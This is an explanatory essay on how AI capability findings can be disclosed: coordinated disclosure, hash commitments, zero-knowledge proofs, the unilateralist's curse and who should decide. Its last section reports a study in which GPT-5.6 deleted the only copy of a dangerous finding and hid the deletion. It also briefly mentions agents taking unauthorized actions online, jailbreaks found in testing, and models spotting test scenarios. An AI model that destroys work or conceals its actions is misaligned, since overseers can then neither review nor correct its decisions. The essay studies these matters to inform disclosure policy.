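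When an outside reviewer checks a company's redactions, the company usually chooses the reviewer and decides what to show them. A reviewer who can judge whether a model might sabotage software may not know whether a sentence about a virus is dangerous, so a biologist should review biology reports. California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to read the unredacted version. A law could require outside review of redactions made on public safety grounds, where the public has the most at stake and the company's explanation is likely to be vaguest.

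### Telling defenders before the public

Reports released with a model come too late for people who need months to prepare. Wildeford wants companies to disclose a breakthrough capability closer to when they notice it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this without telling attackers at the same time. They adapt coordinated disclosure from software to report dangerous capabilities instead of flaws.

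A finder, who may work for a developer, for a government or independently, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, including agencies responsible for the threatened area, other AI developers, and companies that rent out computing power. The defenders get as much time as possible to respond before the public learns of the capability.

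In one of the paper's two hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is very good at attacking computer systems, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an improvement makes a free biological design tool noticeably better at designing pathogens. No company can withdraw the tool, so the government tracks progress and gradually develops countermeasures.

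The proposal addresses several gaps. Finders often have reasons not to report, and agencies may not know which of them is responsible for a new kind of danger, such as a model that deceives its operators. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal also said that official definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies that fear punishment might then report everything and swamp the coordinator, while others might stay silent because they doubt the law protects them. The proposal calls for a common vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency and for developers to accept reports from independent researchers.

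The paper dates from June 2024, when an executive order required some developers to report to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws, not model capabilities. Even so, the December 2026 encryption warning roughly followed the proposed path, from AI companies to federal agencies and then, without the details, to the public.

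A software embargo can end with a patch, but no similar event marks when to tell the public about findings on a model's knowledge of biology. Without a deadline, "maximal time to respond" could become permanent secrecy, and officials who had done nothing would have little reason to end it. A coordinator could set a deadline for each report, perhaps six months away, by which the coordinator must either publish a notice that the capability exists or explain to an independent reviewer why not. The operational details could stay private for much longer.

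## Showing that a finding is real without releasing the method

Announcing that a dangerous capability exists gives attackers little help, but other people have little reason to believe the claim without evidence. The best evidence is often the exploit or prompt that the finder wants to withhold. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too good at hacking for public release and gave access to about 50 organizations. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Outsiders could check very few of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic would not describe over 99% of the flaws the model had found because they were still unpatched.

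Cryptographers have tools that let a finder prove part of such a claim while keeping the rest secret.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a digest. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the digest to the file or find two files with the same digest. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different digest. Under the common function SHA-256, for example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

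Suppose a finder has a jailbreak that worked on 31 of 40 requests, and she wants to be able to prove later that she had it in March.

1. She writes a report that contains the method and the results.
2. On March 1 she computes the report's digest and posts it somewhere that other people keep copies, such as a public mailing list.
3. She keeps the report private while the developer works on a fix.
4. On June 1 she releases the report.
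5. Anyone can compute the digest of the released report and compare it with the one from March.

If the digests match, she had exactly this report on March 1. If she had changed 31 to 39 in May, they would differ. But a match doesn't show that the jailbreak ever worked, because she could have written a false report in March. Until June, nobody can even tell whether the report has any content.

The finder also has to prevent attackers from guessing what her secret file says. If the file were one sentence naming one of 10,000 programs, an attacker could compute the digest of each possible sentence and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

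A dishonest finder could post digests of 100 predictions and later open only the one that came true. Readers should therefore ask how many digests the finder posted and what happened to the others.

### Anthropic's digests for unpatched flaws

Carlini and colleagues included digests of 15 unpublished files in their April report. The files described flaws in, or contained working attacks on, software such as web browsers, operating systems and cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty".

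In April, the digests were therefore no evidence that the model was dangerous. Better evidence came from the few patched flaws that anyone could inspect, and from contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The digests did make Anthropic accountable, because it could not later replace a trivial flaw with a more impressive one.

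A digest doesn't reveal the finding, but the text published with it can help attackers. The April report said that FreeBSD, an operating system, had a further flaw that was still unfixed, so attackers could infer that a search there would probably succeed. The report also mentioned a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but did not name the product.

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger of digests that reveals less. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each entry shows only a digest and a date until Anthropic has told the maintainers about the flaw. The entry then shows the flaw's severity, and it names the software only when the disclosure period ends. Digests stay on the list even if Anthropic withdraws the finding, so outsiders can see how many of the underlying documents it never released. These documents include detailed technical descriptions, which makes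 them very hard to guess.

When the ledger opened, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 629. The ledger then held 7,349 digests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the digest. An outsider who wants proof of a date can instead rely on when someone else first saved a copy of the ledger.

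Outsiders also have to check that the company opens its digests on time. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports one such check, which Garrity did for the security firm VulnCheck about three weeks after the launch. He found 10 flaws whose digests were still unopened after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described publicly in April was missing from the ledger at the time but had been added by November. He also found patches that predated Anthropic's reports, so other people may have found some of the flaws first.

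The best evidence on whether the flaws are real comes from people who examined them. By November, security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, a color-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend says they are different colors. She hides them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same color, he could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colors differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

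The computer version usually shows that someone knows a secret input that makes a public program produce a certain result. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that they add up to 5, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used such a proof in March 2026. Most cryptocurrencies and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. The researchers wanted people to prepare, but they thought that publishing their circuits (the sequences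 of operations a quantum computer would run) could help attackers. Giving the estimate without evidence would also have been a problem. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) argues that unfounded claims can themselves damage a currency by undermining confidence in it.

In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit for one step that the full attack repeats many times. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong. It also counted the circuit's qubits and Toffoli gates (resource-intensive operations) and checked that both counts stayed within stated limits. For one circuit, the limits were 1,175 logical qubits, each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The proof showed that the program had finished without an error.

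A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing 9,024 random tests. A circuit that failed on one input in 10,000 would still pass about 41% of the time, but Trail of Bits notes that the attack can tolerate rare failures. The proof doesn't cover the number of physical qubits or how long the attack would take, both of which depend on assumptions about future hardware. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, considered the approach reasonable in principle for "a disclosure problem that has no good precedent".

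Two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates, and the proof passed Google's own check. The firm had exploited bugs in Google's program and had discovered nothing about quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But the forgery shows that readers who accept such a proof are trusting the software behind it instead of the scientists' word. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions. Anyone else who discloses a finding this way should do the same.

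### Why this does not work for an uplift trial

A computer can test a quantum circuit by simulating it, but it cannot test whether an uplift trial took place as described. In the invented trial, 12 of 30 novices succeeded with a model and 4 of 30 succeeded without it. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret spreadsheet contains those results, but anyone could make up such a spreadsheet. The proof could not show that the participants were novices, that the comparison group avoided AI, or that the scorers marked the work fairly.

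Hash commitments help a little more. If the team posts a hash of its analysis plan before the trial, it cannot later change its definition of success without people noticing. If it posts a hash of each day's records, a later auditor can tell whether anyone has edited them. The auditor still needs some reason to believe that the records were accurate when the team made them, such as confirmation from an independent observer who was in the room. A few trusted people can then examine the evidence through outside review and managed access.

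A finder can demonstrate a jailbreak more easily, with a test like the one with the colored balls. A referee chooses 20 requests that the model normally refuses but whose answers would be harmless, and the finder runs them while the referee watches only the replies. If the model answers 18 of them, the referee has good evidence that the method works without ever seeing the prompt. The referee must make sure the replies come from the model in question, perhaps by asking the developer to confirm them from its records.

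### A disclosure ladder

Most findings need something simpler than a cryptographic proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research:

- **L0, public:** the code, the overall results and, where the law allows, the data.
- **L1, public with redactions:** the same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for the cuts.
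- **L2, controlled access:** sensitive material goes only to vetted outsiders, who can repeat the work or try to break it.
- **L3, delayed release:** the researchers announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. Whenever researchers restrict something, they would record in a public log the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the people who approved it. Readers could then tell a deliberate restriction from a careless omission, and object if the date passed without a review. Adding a cryptographic digest of the withheld file would also let them check that the version eventually released was the original.

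L2 limits who sees the material and L3 limits when, so the levels don't form a single scale from open to secret. A dangerous biology result might need both limits, and there might never be a safe time to release it. The log entry can also create a small attention hazard, as a description of a redaction can.

Controlled access is useful only if someone checks the work. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or outside adversarial testing of its main claim. The sample was small and one person coded all the papers, but the result suggests that secrecy is not the only reason findings go unchecked.

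### Three cryptography disclosures

Three AI discoveries in cryptography in 2026 led to very different disclosures.

| Discovery | What became public | What defenders could do | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | The attack | Drop HAWK before anyone relied on it | The attack itself |
| Lattice results, November | Four papers and an outside panel's assessment | Keep using the current standards and continue the move to them | The proofs, by computer, and the panel's reasoning |
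| Unpublished discoveries, December | That they exist and affect some encryption now in use | Replace older encryption sooner, without knowing what to replace first | Only that officials in two countries vouched for them |

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had more reason than anyone to defend it, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was real.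 Publishing the attack endangered no users because nobody had deployed HAWK, while keeping it secret could have let a weak design become a standard.

The lattice results could have caused more alarm, because current US standards for quantum-resistant encryption rely on related mathematics. Anthropic's proofs were in a form that a computer can check, so outsiders could verify them without trusting the company. But verifying the proofs doesn't show whether a bank's encryption is safe. The outside panel found that the standards still hold, though it expects the attack to improve. Three days later, NIST said it remained confident in the standards.

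The public has only officials' word for the unpublished discoveries. Britain's confirmation may not be fully independent of the American warning, because it relied on classified channels. The agencies could have posted a cryptographic digest of the technical report at almost no risk, which would let people check years later what the agencies knew in December 2026.

Proving the discovery now would be harder. If the discovery can be used to break real keys, an outsider could create a new key and challenge whoever made the discovery to break it, which would be convincing without revealing the method. But the outsider would have to know which kind of key to create, and the agencies have deliberately not named the algorithm. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation, because it hides the method but not the claim being proved.

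### When knowing that it is possible is enough

Someone who learns that an attack exists has a better reason to look for it. Anthropic's search for the HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Suppose a criminal group with a similar model could make $1 million from an attack on some widely used algorithm, and the search would cost $100,000. If the group thinks the search has a 5% chance of success, it can expect to make only $50,000, less than the search would cost. A credible warning that names the algorithm might raise the chance to 50% and the expected amount to $500,000. If the warning leaves ten equally likely algorithms, the chance for each falls back to 5%, and the group again has no reason to start.

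Vagueness makes defenders' work harder too, because they also have ten algorithms to worry about. One solution is to tell the people who can fix the problem, under embargo, which algorithm it is, and give the public advice that applies to all ten.

Google's withheld quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography went unmatched for 63 days. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, then published circuits with almost as few qubits as Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney thought that the secrecy had attracted more attention than ordinary publication would have, and that knowing a solution exists can remove the hardest part of finding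 it. His team had also described the main technique in a paper published in October 2025.

It is hard to say how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. He had already coauthored a paper with a similarly low number of qubits, though its circuit needed about a thousand times as many gates, so he might have succeeded without it.

The delay also did little good in this case, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits, and Google's own target for replacing its vulnerable encryption is 2029. Two months of secrecy would matter much more for an attack that works on ordinary computers and that a vendor can patch in 60 days. Trail of Bits argues that even then, a zero-knowledge proof can persuade people to install the patch but cannot replace later publication of the details, which defenders rely on.

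## Who should decide: one researcher, a committee or an outside body

Several people often hold the same dangerous finding, for example when ten people have run the same experiment or three developers have received the same jailbreak report. Any of them can publish it, and the others' silence then makes no difference. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such a group will publish harmful findings too often even if every member cares only about the common good. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

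### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose ten people hold the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. None of them knows this, so each estimates the value with an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person publishes if her estimate is above zero.

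One person gets this wrong only if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.159, or about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten gets it wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So the finding comes out 82% of the time, although most of the ten would usually keep it private. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. If publication required six of the ten to agree, the finding would come out only about 0.2% of the time.

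The risk that someone publishes grows with the number of people who know. For a worse disclosure, with a true value of −2, the risk is 21% with ten people and 60% with forty. This makes it harder for a finder to seek advice, because everyone she gives the full details to could also publish.

By the same arithmetic, a group will often block good disclosures if any member can veto them. If a disclosure's true value is +1, each of ten people has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so if each has a veto, at least one will block it 82% of the time. The six-of-ten rule would let it through about 99% of the time. If a finder needs separate approval from her employer, the developer, a journal and a government agency, and each is as accurate as the people in the example, half the disclosures worth +1 will still be blocked.

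A mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken publication, because the researcher can still publish later. But somebody has to reopen the question, and a body that has blocked publication rarely has a reason to.

### Pooling, discounting and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this.

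The most direct approach is to share evidence and estimates. If the ten people average their estimates, their errors mostly cancel out. When the true value is −1, the average is above zero only about 0.08% of the time, which is even better than the vote. However, people who have seen and discussed the same evidence can still disagree, and some will not report their estimates honestly.

A person who cannot consult anyone can discount her own estimate of the value of publishing. Her decision matters only if everyone else who has the finding would stay silent, so she should ask what publishing is probably worth if her estimate is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, the best rule for two people is to publish only if the estimate is above 0.54, and for four people only if it is above 1. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone publishes a finding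 worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a finding worth +1 is still published 94% of the time. To use the rule, she needs only a rough guess of how many others have the finding.

A researcher can also keep her own opinion and let someone else decide. In the model, even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because only one person's error would count. A majority vote is better, since one wildly mistaken person cannot swing it. If a vote is impossible, she can try to predict the result and publish only if she expects most of the others to agree.

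Groups have sometimes invented a procedure when none existed. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

It is less clear who should get a vote. If only people who could publish a jailbreak can vote, the vote leaves out researchers who thought jailbreaks too dangerous to look for, which tilts it toward publication. It also leaves out everyone an attack might hurt. Bostrom and colleagues, however, suggest that someone who plans to ignore the result should perhaps not have a vote.

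A recent case in cryptography shows that coordination can be fragile. In December 2026, when US agencies warned about unpublished discoveries affecting encryption, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued a joint statement urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Agreeing on one text is a form of pooling. But the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had signed the statement, also remarked that there were worse things than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used kind of encryption, according to Zvi (2026) in *AI #197*. The remark revealed no method, but it told readers more about the scale of the problem than the agencies had chosen to.

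### Where the remedies fail

Pooling judgments works because independent errors cancel out, but people in the same field often make the same errors. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source that all ten share, such as a flawed benchmark. Their average is then wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 0.08% if their errors were independent. If they share the whole error, the average is wrong 16% of the time, the same as for one person. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because people who think alike are less likely to include one extreme optimist.

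A reader commenting on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes a population where 90% take their opinions from one guru. Their votes would look like overwhelming agreement but reflect only one person's judgment. Pressure to conform also stops people from forming the independent opinions that make a vote worth holding. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which seems right for researchers who can argue freely about a finding's danger without releasing it.

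Secrecy can also prevent consultation, because telling advisers about a hazardous finding may itself be the disclosure in dispute. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by describing the kind of harm, the number of successful attempts and the likely time to a fix, but not the method. Her advisers will then judge less accurately, but she won't have given more people a method they could publish.

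The strongest objection to a principle of conformity is historical. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them, so under the principle he would have had to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote including outsiders might have favored Ellsberg.

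*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and deference already hold people back, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. That is too optimistic for AI findings, because capable people who had read the same report disagreed completely about how dangerous the Amazon jailbreak was.

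In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse is most serious where no institution would catch an individual's mistake later. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks such safeguards are likely to be missing for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. By this test, wrongly publishing a narrow jailbreak is a tolerable mistake if the developer can block it within days, but it is more serious to publish a method for breaking encryption already in use, because nobody can correct that mistake.

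### When the people deciding would lose by publishing

The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public. But a company that discloses a danger in its own product may lose sales, face new regulation or have to delay a launch.

Suppose that, in the model, a disclosure is worth +1 to the public but the company would lose 1.5, and its employees count the company's loss as if it were the public's. Each employee then favors publication only if she estimates its value to the public at more than 1.5.

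| Who decides | Chance of publishing if the true value is +1 | Chance of publishing if the true value is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One impartial person | 84% | 16% |
| One biased employee | 31% | 0.6% |
| Six of ten biased employees | 5% | Practically zero |
| Any one of ten biased employees | 98% | 6% |

The vote makes things worse because it cancels out the random errors and leaves the bias that all ten share. Letting any employee publish gives the best results in the table because the curse, which favors publication, counteracts the company's interest in withholding. This result illustrates the case for Ellsberg with numbers. In practice, an employee who acts alone risks her job, often with little legal protection, so the share of such disclosures that come out would be far below 98%.

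There is some evidence that companies hold back unwelcome research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws. That December, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that one of its economists had left after complaining that his team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits.

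Both reports relied largely on unnamed insiders, and neither concerned a weapon or a cyberattack. They support the claim that commercial interests affect what companies publish more strongly than the claim that any company has buried a dangerous-capability finding. The same pattern appears in benchmark reporting. *the perilous state of frontier ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the leading laboratories consistently report capability scores but leave most safety benchmarks blank.

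The conflict may sharpen if companies stop releasing their best models. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese article about the insiders' warnings of November 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping their strongest models internal and reaching the public only through products for business, science and similar fields. Outside researchers would then be much less likely to discover dangerous capabilities themselves, and the public would rely far more on the companies to disclose them.

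A company can also have an honest reason for silence, because an announcement can create an attention hazard. But outsiders could not tell whether a company was silent for that reason or to protect itself. One solution is for the company to report the finding to a third party, which would decide whether to acknowledge it publicly. The third party would need the right to publish over the company's objection, because a company can ignore advice that goes against its interests.

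### Five possible deciders

The finder, the company's leadership, a journal, a government institute and an independent panel all have different weaknesses.

| Who decides | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Knows the finding best, but may know little about attackers | Gains credit by publishing, but may lose a job | Hours | Reputation, and sometimes a court |
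| A company's leadership or board | Can test models that nobody else can see | Poor, because bad news costs money | Days | Shareholders and regulators |
| A journal | Good on the science, uneven on security | Good, though editors like striking papers | Weeks or months | Readers and other scientists |
| A government institute | Can draw on secret intelligence | Free of sales pressure, but not of political pressure | Days to months | Ministers and legislators, when secrecy allows |
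| An independent panel | As good as its members | Good, if the company neither picks nor pays them | Days if it already exists, months if not | Weak, unless it publishes its reasons |

#### The author

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell no one, and other scientists were probably making the same discovery and the same decision. When war broke out, he thought Germany was likely to be working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat understood the physics as well as almost anyone, but his decision to speak depended on a guess about German plans, and his expertise was of little use in making it.

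Forty years later, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that let a small elite control nuclear policy. Four governments are thought to have had the secret, and all had kept it, but the magazine's decision was enough to make it public.

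#### The company

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of the July breach. The report was unflattering and covered misaligned behavior in training and gaps in the company's safeguards. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI linked to a separate METR report, one of whose authors worked with a METR colleague and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organization. A company can thus publish damaging findings and let outsiders give their own account. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed completely silent, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. A worrying result that no outsider has seen would be a harder test of the company's willingness to publish.

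Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* explains changes to what the company redacts and to how it governs and reviews such reports. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the main risk assessment. Claude may catch errors that people miss, but its review can't replace one by someone Anthropic does not control.

#### The journal

In the early 2000s, two published studies raised fears that their findings could help people develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for such risks and to seek outside advice on difficult ones. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have reduced the unilateralist's curse, because an author could no longer simply submit a risky paper to one journal after another until an editor misjudged it. AI researchers can avoid this check more easily, since many post their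 papers online without going through a journal.

#### The government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and has published results unfavorable to their developers. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that in August 2026 an evaluation in Britain found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release, it also found universal jailbreaks for hacking, and finding them took only hours. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The public learned that the jailbreaks existed and how long they took to find, which is about all it needed to know.

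An institute can do this only if the developer cooperates. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testers may be unable to establish that a model is safe, and that the developer can ignore their objections.

Auditors can avoid that dependence by testing a product as ordinary customers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026, and made public on November 18. All four produced what it judged to be feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the GAO named the four products but labeled the results A to D, and that the GAO's summary does not match letters to names. The summary therefore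 doesn't show attackers which model would help most with a given attack, or customers which is safest. Since all four failed, withholding the match probably did the public little harm, but it would have done more if three had passed.

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most capable models. Someone who hands a finding to an agency under that framework cannot check how the agency will judge it. Leaving the decision to governments can also recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the government with the most favorable view of a disclosure is the most likely to allow it.

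#### The independent panel

The advisory board that authorized publication of the laboratory uplift trial had the expertise but, as is usual, was not fully independent. Two of its ten members came from organizations that had paid for the trial.

Armstrong observed a similar problem in research on flu viruses, where scientists facing criticism relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities resembled their own. A panel needs people who understand the work, and most such people belong to the field that does it. Adding a few outside members, such as a hospital's security chief or a public health official, would make shared errors less likely but would not produce certainty. The NSABB's members split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper after reading the same material.

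A researcher can reasonably make some of these decisions alone, such as reporting a jailbreak privately to the developer. Publishing the method most needs other people's judgment because it can't be undone. A standing panel could make that decision by majority vote within a fixed time, with no member holding a veto. The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks could provide such a panel, but it would still need a rule for missed deadlines. Publishing a notice that the jailbreak exists, without the method, would prevent delay from blocking disclosure entirely.

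### When an AI agent holds the finding

AI agents now do research with little supervision, so a model may be the first to find a hazardous result and have to choose what to tell people. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in a staged version of this situation.

Each model received a prompt describing it as an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organization and could send no other message. The prompt included a note that reports often leaked to the military. It listed one main finding and two or three routine ones from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics), without describing any of them as dangerous. For instance, it might list a proof of a fast method for factoring large numbers,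 leaving the model to infer that this would break much of today's encryption. The experimenters wrote eight main findings for each field, five of which had both beneficial and harmful uses.

When told about the leaks, GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the finding and did not report it. In one mathematics episode it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and they reported every deletion.

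These figures come from an unusual situation. The discoveries were invented, and the model could not consult anyone or report privately, as a careful human finder would do first. The line about no human finding the result in a lifetime also made deletion look unusually effective, since no rival was likely to publish the same thing soon. Models may also act differently when they suspect a test. In separate research, AISI found that all the models it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked. The difference between the models is more informative than the 93% figure, because all four faced the same kind of scenario and only GPT-5.6 regularly hid what it had done.

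GPT-5.6 may have been right that some of these results were too dangerous to send through an insecure channel, and a person might have left them out too. But if an agent deletes the only copy and says nothing, nobody can overturn its decision because nobody knows it made one. If it leaves out the details and reports that it has withheld something, people can still examine the result and decide whether to disclose it. More copies of the same model would not provide a second opinion, since they would probably share most of its errors.
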